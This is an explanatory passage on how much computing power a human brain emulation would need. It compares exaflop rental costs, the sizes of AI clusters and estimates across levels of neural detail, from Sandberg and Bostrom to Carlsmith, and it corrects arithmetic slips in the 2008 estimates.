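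### Renting an exaflop

A project that needs an exaflop for only a few weeks has no reason to buy one rather than rent. The owner's costs set a rough lower limit on the long-run rental price. If a company runs the average chips of late 2025 continuously for four years, the chips for a 16-bit exaflop cost about $330 an hour. With H100s at $26,000 each, they cost about $750 an hour.

Electricity adds less to the cost than it does for a 64-bit supercomputer. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, draws 946 megawatts and is equivalent to 1.112 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 0.86 megawatts per 16-bit exaflop. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent, so the electricity costs between $100 and $130 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

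The customer also has to pay for networks, buildings, staff, idle hours and the owner's profit. At a round figure of $3 an hour for each H100, a 16-bit exaflop would cost about $3,000 an hour, and $1 million would pay for two weeks. That may be enough for a test, but if an emulation needed a 16-bit exaflop, running it at that price would cost far more than hiring a person.

In a 2004 study that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, DeBenedictis was much more hopeful, arguing that a dollar could eventually pay for 5 to 8 trillion FLOP/s for a year, including the machine and its running costs. At that price, an exaflop would cost $14 to $23 an hour. The chips and electricity for a 16-bit exaflop currently cost about twenty to thirty times that.

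### The largest AI clusters

AI companies already own far more than one exaflop of computing power. Epoch AI measures their data centres in H100-equivalents. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, each H100-equivalent stands for 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, and the speed at 16 bits is half that. The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into operations a second for some of the sites that have held the record for largest AI data centre since 2024. The last row uses the current estimate for Colossus 2.

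| Date | Site and owner | H100-equivalents | 16-bit exaflops | 8-bit exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 100,000 | 100 | 200 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, SpaceXAI | 200,000 | 200 | 400 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 | 300 | 590 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 470,000 | 470 | 930 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 | 750 | 1,500 |
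| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 1,100 | 2,200 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher figure for Colossus 2, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 1,500 exaflops at 16 bits. All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and many are estimates based on satellite images and permits, which makes them quite uncertain.

The record has doubled about every seven months, much faster than the price of computing has fallen. Colossus 2 is about eleven times as large as Colossus 1 was in September 2024. Over that period, the computing power per dollar of AI chips grew perhaps two and a half times, so most of the growth came from higher spending. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A site of about a thousand 16-bit exaflops therefore costs tens of millions of dollars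 per exaflop, more than the $11 million that the chips alone would suggest.

A brain emulation project that needed one 16-bit exaflop would use about a thousandth of Colossus 2's computing power. It would have to outbid AI companies for it or interest one of them in the project. ITPro quotes a TOP500 estimate that five US companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

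### Has the million-dollar exaflop arrived?

A single project cannot yet afford an exaflop at 64, 16 or 8 bits. At the average chip price of late 2025, even a 4-bit exaflop would cost nearly $3 million, and it is doubtful whether a brain model could work at such low precision.

Epoch AI finds that AI chips have delivered about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar grows tenfold in about 5.8 years, which is closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's commodity forecast than to their supercomputer forecast. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

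If growth continues at 49 per cent a year, the chips for an 8-bit exaflop will cost $1 million in about 2030, and those for a 16-bit exaflop in about 2032. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 36 to 66 per cent, puts the 16-bit date between 2030 and 2033. Sandberg and Bostrom's $1 million was in 2007 dollars and is worth about $1.5 million now, so adjusting for inflation would bring these dates forward by about a year. Paying for a complete machine instead of only the chips would push them back by at least as much. The trend is based on only three years of sales, ending before the component shortages of late 2026.

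A project that needs 64-bit arithmetic would have to wait much longer, because the price would have to fall more than 300-fold. If the price kept falling at its average rate between Roadrunner and El Capitan, that would take until about 2042.

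## How much computing does each level of brain detail need?

Whether a brain emulation needs an exaflop, or much more or less, depends mainly on how finely the model divides the brain. Forecasters usually estimate the running compute by counting the model's parts:

running compute = number of parts × FLOP to update one part × updates per second

Moving to the next level of detail can raise the total a thousandfold, because it usually increases all three factors. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the method to eight levels of detail and warned that their counts were only order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

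### The cost of a single neuron

In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted the operations in eleven models of a neuron. The simplest is the integrate-and-fire model, in which incoming current raises a voltage that slowly leaks away. When the voltage reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. One update takes four operations and a comparison, and one update per millisecond is enough.

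The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 also represents the ion channels, the pores in the membrane that produce a spike by opening and closing. It has four equations, one for the voltage and three for the state of the channels. To trace the shape of each spike, the computer must update the model about every 0.1 milliseconds. Each update takes 120 operations, so a millisecond of brain time takes 1,200.

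Izhikevich's own model needs only 13 operations per millisecond. With suitable settings, it can reproduce all twenty firing patterns in his survey, including bursts and spikes that appear only when an inhibitory signal ends. It doesn't represent ion channels, so a modeller cannot set its parameters by measuring the channels of a real cell. Izhikevich called the integrate-and-fire model "one of the worst models to use in simulations" because it misses most of the twenty patterns.

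For the 10^11 neurons that Sandberg and Bostrom assume, the integrate-and-fire model would take about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, Izhikevich's model 1.3 × 10^15 and the Hodgkin–Huxley model 1.2 × 10^17. These totals are for neurons modeled as single points and exclude the computation needed to simulate synapses.

Later researchers have questioned Izhikevich's ranking. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) list three beliefs that became widely accepted after his paper: that the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes too much computation to be practical, that Izhikevich's model is as efficient as integrate-and-fire, and that it is more efficient than Hodgkin–Huxley. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the conclusions of different studies depend on how accuracy is measured and how the program is written. They say Izhikevich's model takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond if run coarsely but hundreds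 or thousands if run accurately, which would remove most or all of its advantage over Hodgkin–Huxley. The middle factor in the formula can therefore vary a hundredfold even for a single point neuron.

### From populations to proteins

The table lists the factors and totals that Sandberg and Bostrom give for the four levels most relevant to emulation, along with the totals their factors actually produce.

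| Level of detail | Parts | FLOP per part | Updates per second | Printed total (FLOP/s) | Total from the factors (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

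They also describe two coarser levels, which represent whole brain regions or mental functions, but give no figure for the computing these would need.

**The population model** averages the neurons within each of 10^8 groups of about a thousand, so it leaves out individual spikes and differences between neurons in the same group. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people recognise some images faster than such averages could form. John Fiala, who drew up the original list of levels for the 2007 workshop, thought a model would have to include at least spiking neurons to capture what is specific to an individual's brain. If he was right, the 10^15 figure applies to a brain simulation, not to an emulation of a particular person.

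**The spiking network** represents each neuron as a point and gives each synapse its own strength and a small amount of changing state. It leaves out the shape of the neuron's branches, the ion channels and the chemistry inside the cell. The printed factors multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, but the printed total is 10^18, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain the difference. The product would be 10^18 with 10^14 connections instead of 10^15, or with one operation per connection instead of ten.

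The tenfold gap is awkward because the popular claim that a spiking model of the brain needs one exaflop is based on the 10^18 figure. The update rate may also be too low. Sandberg and Bostrom say elsewhere that capturing the timing of spikes probably requires steps shorter than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, but their table uses one-millisecond steps. Steps of 0.4 milliseconds would raise the total to 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second. But the estimates they collected from other writers for this level are lower, from about 10^15 to 10^18. Those writers mostly assumed fewer synapses, and counted an operation when a neuron fires instead of ten at every step.

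An emulation at the **electrophysiology** level divides each neuron into compartments and models their ion channels and electrical currents, but leaves out most of the cell's chemistry. Modellers usually make each compartment short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5 per cent from one to the next. On a long unbranched fibre, compartments can be 100 to 200 micrometres long (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), but neurons branch so often that most compartments have to be 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow 10^4 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse.

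At this level, the printed figure of 10^22 FLOP/s seems too high. A thousand operations per millisecond is a million per second, which across 10^15 compartments makes 10^21 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^22 requires treating the thousand operations as a single update, repeated 10^4 times a second. Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond for each compartment gives 1.2 × 10^21, which supports the lower total. If this correction and the earlier one are both right, a compartment model needs about a hundred times as much computing as a spiking network, rather than ten thousand times.

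**The metabolome** is the set of small molecules inside a cell. This level adds the concentrations of about a hundred of them, including neurotransmitters, in each compartment, and leaves out proteins and gene activity. Sandberg and Bostrom also increase the number of compartments tenfold, without saying why. Their total of 10^25 is multiplied correctly, but it assumes that the computer updates every concentration 10^4 times a second. They note that chemical processes in neurons take anywhere from less than a millisecond to weeks. If ten updates a second were enough for nearly all the concentrations, the total would fall to about 10^22.

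Still finer models would need 10^26 FLOP/s to include proteins, 10^27 for the states of protein complexes, 10^30 for their positions in the cell and 10^43 for individual molecules.

### A thousandfold error in the appendix

In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a compartment model needs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, far less than the estimate in their main table. They assume 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron, and 1,200 operations per compartment. They cite Izhikevich for the 1,200, but his count covers only one millisecond of brain time. A full second takes 1.2 million operations per compartment, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This looks like a slip in the appendix, since they state his unit correctly in their main text.

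The error could easily mislead someone asking whether an exaflop is enough. If the printed figure were right, Frontier could run a compartment model of a human brain in real time. With the corrected figure, the model would need about 550 machines as fast as LineShine or, in 16-bit arithmetic, slightly more than the theoretical peak of Colossus 2.

The memory figure beside it in the appendix, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, is also wrong. Fourteen one-byte quantities for each of 10^15 compartments take 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which is close to the 10,000 terabytes in Sandberg and Bostrom's main storage table. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the wrong figure in 2025 as the upper end of the 2008 storage estimates.

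### What the 2007 poll is worth

Participants in the workshop poll favoured levels 4 to 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale (the spiking network, electrophysiology and the metabolome). The printed figures for these levels range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, so the computing power needed to run an emulation remains uncertain by a factor of ten million.

Fiala thought an emulation would probably need level 6 detail or finer to capture the effects of ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses. Others thought level 5 was the minimum for reproducing an individual brain.

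The workshop poll is weak evidence about how much detail a brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people answered or how the question was worded. The thirteen participants they thank by name include an economist and three philosophers as well as specialists in neuroscience and computing. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are also more likely than other scientists to think it feasible, and someone who believes that every molecule matters has little reason to attend. The poll does show which levels informed enthusiasts took seriously in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom used it to decide where to concentrate their analysis.

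### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the count for two kinds of model. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses respond to each spike with a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex one divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Its synapses use up a limited supply of resources when active and recover afterwards, so successive spikes in a rapid series have less and less effect.

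The estimates follow a method from a 2014 paper by Skocik and Long. For each model, one counts the arithmetic operations in the equations for a neuron and for a synapse, then multiplies each count by the number of updates per second and by the number of neurons or synapses in the animal's brain. In the basic version, the computer updates every neuron and synapse at every time step, which is typically 0.1 milliseconds long.

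The table shows their conclusions about hardware alongside a rough check on the more complex model. The check multiplies the number of neurons by five compartments per neuron and by Izhikevich's 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment. It leaves out synapses, which often account for most of the computation.

| Animal | Neurons | Five-compartment neurons alone (FLOP/s) | Hardware needed, according to Zanichelli and colleagues |
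|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 2 × 10^9 | A modern GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 8 × 10^11 | A modern GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 4 × 10^14 | A relatively small cluster of GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 5 × 10^17 | A large cluster, within the reach of the largest AI systems |

The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so a single operation on each every 0.1 milliseconds would take 1 to 10 exaflops. At its original size, Colossus 1 had a 16-bit peak of about 100 exaflops, which is 10 to 100 times as much.

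Schons, a lead author of the 2025 report, gives lower figures in a companion to it, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. According to one of the guide's notes, a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and the whole mouse brain about 0.1 petaflops. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would need 26 to 340 petaflops. But a mouse neuron has thousands of synapses, and one operation on each every 0.1 milliseconds would already take more than 10 million FLOP/s. The guide's figures therefore make sense only if the computer updates synapses when spikes arrive rather than at every time step.

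The guide gives inconsistent estimates of the computing needed to simulate a neuron. Its summary gives 1 to 10 million operations a second for a neuron and its synapses, but another note gives 50,000 to 350,000. For 86 billion neurons, the lowest figure comes to about 4 petaflops and the highest to about 860.

Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic for the processing but 32-bit numbers for the memory. The processing assumption may be too optimistic for a neuron's voltage. Near the resting voltage of about −65 millivolts, the standard 16-bit format can only represent steps of 0.06 millivolts. A change of less than half that in one update is lost to rounding, so a voltage that should drift by 0.2 millivolts per millisecond would stay fixed if the computer updated it every 0.1 milliseconds. A programmer could avoid this by keeping the voltages in 32 bits, but would lose some of the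 speed of low-precision chips.

### What the 2025 estimates leave out

The most serious omission is learning. Neither model lets synapses change strength permanently, so neither could form new memories, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation without such changes would probably resemble a severely confused person with amnesia. Adding these changes would require storing and updating more information about each synapse.

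Both models also leave out glia and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond. These could matter a great deal for behaviour without adding much to the computing. If each of the brain's roughly 84 billion non-neuronal cells took as much computing to model as a neuron, the total would only about double. To follow chemicals outside the cells, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest dividing the brain into a grid of small cubes. Their formula gives 1.4 × 10^12 cubes if each is 10 micrometres wide. (They print 1.4 × 10^18, which is the number for cubes 0.1 micrometres wide.) Tracking a hundred chemicals in each cube would involve 1.4 × 10^14 quantities, far fewer than the 10^16 in their compartment model.

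The number of compartments has a much larger effect. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith for the view that two to five are enough in many situations, but say that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000. Going from five compartments to 10,000 multiplies the computing power needed for the neurons by 2,000, which accounts for most of the difference between the 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in the table above and the 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a full compartment model.

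Schons defines a "biologically faithful" emulation much more strictly than either of the 2025 models. It would have detailed multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, several types of non-neural cell and interacting neuromodulators. Schons places it between levels 5 and 7 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, where their printed figures run from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues' claim that a large AI cluster could handle a human brain therefore applies to models that fall well short of what Schons, their co-author, would call faithful.

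### Noise and chemistry

The finest levels of detail seem unnecessary if the brain cannot use them reliably. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on the neuron's branches, and a spine may hold only a few copies of a given molecule, so chemical reactions there are partly random. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work on chemical networks that could store information by settling into either of two stable states. In volumes below about a femtolitre (one cubic micrometre), chance fluctuations make these states unstable.

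A brain that works in spite of such noise cannot depend on the exact position of every molecule, which is a good reason to doubt that an emulation needs 10^43 FLOP/s. The noise is less helpful for deciding which of the less demanding levels is enough. Synapses keep their strengths despite the noise, so something must protect them, and Sandberg and Bostrom think protein complexes or membranes probably do. A model might then have to represent the statistics of those complexes, but not each complex individually.

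Small errors could also build up through learning. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of their two neurons fires first, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. A model with slightly mistimed spikes might look accurate over a few seconds but still learn the wrong things over several months.

There is some evidence that the chemistry of learning can be simplified. About 200 chemical species help change the strength of synapses, but many may be duplicates that make a few basic functions more robust. Sandberg and Bostrom think a single number for each synapse is very likely too simple, and that a handful of changing quantities would reproduce most of what experimenters observe. They leave open whether an emulation would have to include the whole chain of reactions, or the gene activity that long-term changes depend on.

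An emulation could use spiking networks or compartment models if the brain has scale separation at the synapse, meaning that a few quantities per synapse are enough. If scale separation begins only at the scale where average concentrations can replace individual molecules, the emulation would need to model the metabolome or something finer. Sandberg and Bostrom consider both possible. They think it less likely that a model could use a small column of cortex as its basic unit, which would greatly reduce the computing power needed.

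### How complicated is one neuron?

A point neuron model adds up a neuron's inputs in one place. Real neurons do some of their processing in the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, where inputs that arrive close together can have a larger effect than their sum. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that an emulation might have to model at least some parts of each neuron separately. They cite a 2006 review which found that models that divide a neuron into a few compartments could do most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some processing in dendrites.

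In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed compartment model of a large cell from the cortex. Predicting the model's spikes to the millisecond from its synaptic inputs took a network of five to eight layers. Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, synaptic receptors whose effect depends on the local voltage. When they were removed from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

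The experiment is good evidence that a simple point neuron misses part of what a cortical cell does, but much weaker evidence about the minimum computing needed to reproduce the cell, because another kind of model might need less. The 2021 networks had millions of parameters, and Aaron Spieler and colleagues suspected that the networks needed so many only because they were badly suited to the task. In 2023 the team matched the same compartment model with fewer than 10,000 parameters, using an artificial neuron with slowly fading internal memories and two stages for combining inputs, as in a cell with dendrites.

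By a rough calculation, a better choice of equations could cut the compute needed to run a whole-brain emulation about 500-fold while imitating the same cells. Suppose that each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition every millisecond. A network with five million parameters would then take 10^10 FLOP/s, and 86 billion such networks, one for each neuron, would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. With 10,000 parameters per neuron, the total would be 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

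The comparison suggests that counting the parts of a detailed model can greatly overstate the computing needed to reproduce its behaviour. But neither result establishes how much computing an emulation needs. Both groups' networks imitated a compartment model, so they could not reproduce any chemistry the model left out, and they did not have to reproduce learning. A human brain also contains many types of neuron, some of them probably simpler than a large cortical cell.

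### Testing which details matter

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed an experiment that could narrow the range. Researchers would build a model of a small piece of nervous tissue at the highest resolution they could manage, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a similar approach with roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough that researchers can map them completely and record much of their activity. Researchers could compare each simplified model with the living animal as well as with the detailed model.

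The answer might not carry over to humans, because a human brain has cell types that a fly lacks and has to keep some memories for decades. But if a detail proved essential in a fly, leaving it out of a human emulation would be hard to justify without a specific reason.

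## Could a petaflop machine run an emulation?

A full compartment model needs about a million times the computing power of a petaflop machine. But several people who have studied the question think 10^15 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten, is enough to do what a human brain does. A single Nvidia H100 chip can in theory reach about that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, though it has far too little memory to hold a model of the brain. If the low estimates apply to emulation, computers have been fast enough for years.

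The evidence that a petaflop machine could run an emulation comes partly from programs that already do some of the brain's work with little computing power, and partly from measurements of how rarely neurons fire.

### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started in 1988 with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already knew how to do part of its job. Carlsmith sets out the calculation. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges and movement in one patch of the visual field ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

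10^6 fibres × 10 detections a second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations a second

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000, which gives 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. If one calculation is one FLOP, that is a tenth of a petaflop.

Other ways of scaling up give similar or lower answers. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's figure, which would cut the estimate to about 4 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of neurons, which Anders Sandberg preferred in a debate with Moravec, gives 10^12 to 10^13, and scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15.

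The starting figure of 10^9 is more doubtful because Moravec's calculation leaves out several functions of the retina. The retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to enormous changes in brightness, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points.

Eric Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI programs in 2019. A speech recogniser with near-human accuracy needed about 10^9 FLOP/s. If the brain devotes at least a thousandth of its capacity to that task, its total capacity is equivalent to at most 10^12 FLOP/s. A program that translated a sentence a second needed 10^11 FLOP/s, which implies 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if translation takes one per cent of its capacity. Drexler concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below a petaflop, according to AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collected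 published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

Nobody knows what share of the brain these tasks use, or whether the question makes sense. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. When he tried the method on image classification, he got estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, using shares that he admits are largely made up.

### Energy, synapses and Kurzweil's figures

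In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who later attended the 2007 Oxford workshop, used the brain's energy supply to estimate a limit on its computing power. He assumed that the brain has about 10 watts for signalling and that a spike uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel a millimetre. At that rate, spikes can travel a total of 2 × 10^15 millimetres a second. Merkle estimated that a signal meets about one synapse per millimetre, so the brain can perform at most 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations a second.

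A synaptic operation is not necessarily one FLOP. At ten FLOP each, Merkle's limit would be 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Later work on the brain's energy use supports the idea that spikes are scarce. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the human cortex fire on average only 0.16 times a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. If each of 10^15 synapses received 1.8 spikes a second, together they would receive 1.8 × 10^15 a second, very close to Merkle's limit. Some of the agreement must be luck, because Lennie's figures are for the cortex alone and the number of synapses is very uncertain.

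In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 10^14 connections with 200 calculations a second each. If each calculation stands for the arrival of a spike, 200 a second is far too high given Lennie's result, and one a second would reduce the total to 10^14. In 2005 Kurzweil also scaled up from working programs. A program that located sounds needed 10^11 calculations a second to do the work of about a thousandth of the brain, which suggests 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, needed 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 for each neuron, which gives 10^15 for 10^11 neurons.

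Kurzweil thought the requirement would be higher than these figures for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, up to 10^19 calculations a second.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. Its premise is that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that sends the right signals can therefore leave out everything else. He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second.

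The simplest way to model a spike's arrival at a synapse is to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, which would cover Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way the current rises and falls after each spike and leave some room for other complications. The synapses then need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gives the same range for working out when neurons fire. The low end assumes an extremely simple neuron updated every 10 milliseconds, and the high end a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron updated every 0.1 milliseconds. In his view, learning and the brain's other signals would probably not take the total outside that range.

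His functional method uses the same kind of scaling up as Moravec's and Drexler's. He trusted it less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody can say exactly what the visual cortex does.

The limit method uses the physics of erasing information. At body temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ideal computer with the same power supply, using ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, could reach about 10^21 FLOP/s. A simulation could still need more, because a physical process can erase few bits and yet take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about the limit thought the brain's requirement was well below it, and he put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

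The communication method starts from the rate at which signals pass between neurons. AI Impacts compared the brain's signal traffic with that of a small number of computers, and found that a computer with the same traffic would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The comparison assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, an assumption AI Impacts had not investigated.

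Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. His median estimate for the type of brain model that best fits the mechanistic evidence is also about 10^15 FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

Andregg (2023), in the talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* at a workshop on brain emulation, was similarly hopeful about emulation itself. He argued that running one may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, meaning roughly one that reproduces the signals between neurons without most of the chemistry inside them. He expected the requirements to fall over the next five to ten years, which could happen only if modellers learned what to leave out or wrote better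 programs.

Andregg, who co-founded a company that builds optical computers, was more worried about connections than arithmetic. He said that estimates often overlook communication, and put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars for each gigabit per second.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

How much a circuit-level simulation costs depends heavily on how the program treats synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula from a 2007 review of simulation software by Romain Brette and colleagues. It adds the cost of updating neurons to the cost of delivering spikes:

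running compute = a × N/Δt + b × S × r

Here N is the number of neurons, Δt the time between updates of a neuron, S the number of synapses and r the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second. The number of FLOP needed to update a neuron is a, and the number needed to update a synapse is b.

Suppose that 10^11 neurons need updating every 0.1 milliseconds, that 10^15 synapses each receive one spike a second, and that every update takes 10 FLOP:

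- neurons: 10 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^16 FLOP/s
- synapses: 10 × 10^15 × 1 = 10^16 FLOP/s

The total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 20 petaflops. Frontier was 55 times as fast when it entered the ranking in 2022.

If the program instead updates every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, the synapses alone take 10 × 10^15 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s, or ten exaflops. That is 500 times as much computing as before, for the same neurons, synapses and number of operations per update. Sandberg and Bostrom's factors for a spiking network also give 10^19 FLOP/s when multiplied correctly.

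Much of the dispute over whether an emulation needs a petaflop or an exaflop comes from whether the program updates every synapse at each time step or only when a spike arrives. If spikes reach a synapse once a second and the program updates it a thousand times a second, 999 of every 1,000 updates process no new spike. Skipping them reduces the computation by a factor of a thousand, which is the ratio of an exaflop to a petaflop, so two people who agree on every fact about the brain could still give answers a thousand times apart. Carlsmith counts 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second, but 10^17 to 10^18 synaptic updates a second if every synapse needs one each millisecond.

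A program can skip the quiet periods even if a synapse changes during them, provided the change follows a known curve. One example is a synapse recovering its transmitter after a spike. If x is the fraction of transmitter available and it had fallen to x₀ after the last spike, then after a time t it will have recovered to

x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the recovery time. The program stores x₀ and the time of the last spike, and calculates x when the next one arrives. That takes the same few operations whether the gap was five milliseconds or five minutes.

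The current that a spike produces lasts longer than the spike, but simulating it need not take much computation. In a point neuron, if the currents from many synapses all fade at the same rate, their sum fades at that rate too, so the program can keep one running total for the neuron instead of tracking thousands of separate currents.

These shortcuts fail if a synapse responds between spikes to something that no simple formula predicts, such as the changing voltage of the nearby branch or the concentration of a nearby chemical. Updating only on spikes therefore depends partly on an assumption about biology. It is also harder to exploit in practice than in theory, because spikes make the processor access scattered locations in memory.

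### Changing the other assumptions

The table changes one assumption of the 20-petaflop example at a time. All totals are in FLOP/s.

| Change | Neurons | Synapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^16 | 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 0.1 spikes a second | 10^16 | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 10 spikes a second | 10^16 | 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 100 spikes a second | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| 10^14 synapses | 10^16 | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
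| 1 FLOP per synaptic update | 10^16 | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 100 FLOP per synaptic update | 10^16 | 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Neurons updated every millisecond | 10^15 | 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 × 10^17 | 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| Every synapse updated every millisecond | 10^16 | 10^19 | 10^19 |

Some older estimates assumed that each neuron fires about 100 times a second, a rate at which even a spike-driven model would need an exaflop. That rate now looks far too high, given the energy it would require. Measured firing rates may also be too high, because electrodes pick up active cells more readily than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He considers an average of 10 spikes a second possible but unlikely.

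No single change brings the total down to a petaflop, because the neurons and the synapses take ten petaflops each, and reducing one still leaves ten petaflops for the other. Several favourable changes together can. If 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons take 5 FLOP each per millisecond, they need 4.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second at 5 FLOP per spike, they need another 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which brings the total to 9.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, just under a petaflop.

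None of these assumptions is absurd, but together they leave no computing power for anything else. Replacing the integrate-and-fire neurons with Izhikevich's more versatile model would push the computation for neurons alone above a petaflop. The five FLOP for each spike would have to cover both its immediate effect and any learning it causes at the synapse.

### Matching a brain's abilities is not copying it

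Most of the low estimates are for a machine that can do what people do, not a copy of a particular person. Carlsmith says his estimates cover the tasks a generic human brain can perform and leave out continuity with any individual's identity.

He illustrates this with the analogy of someone who studies an existing steel bridge to work out how many bricks it would take to build a new one. The new bridge only has to carry the same traffic, and a better design might use far fewer bricks. Someone matching a brain's abilities can likewise replace its methods with ones that need less computation, but someone emulating a brain without understanding its methods has to reproduce them.

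The retina shows how large the difference might be. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and movement as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations a second. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells spike in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks, scaled up to a million output cells, would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's.

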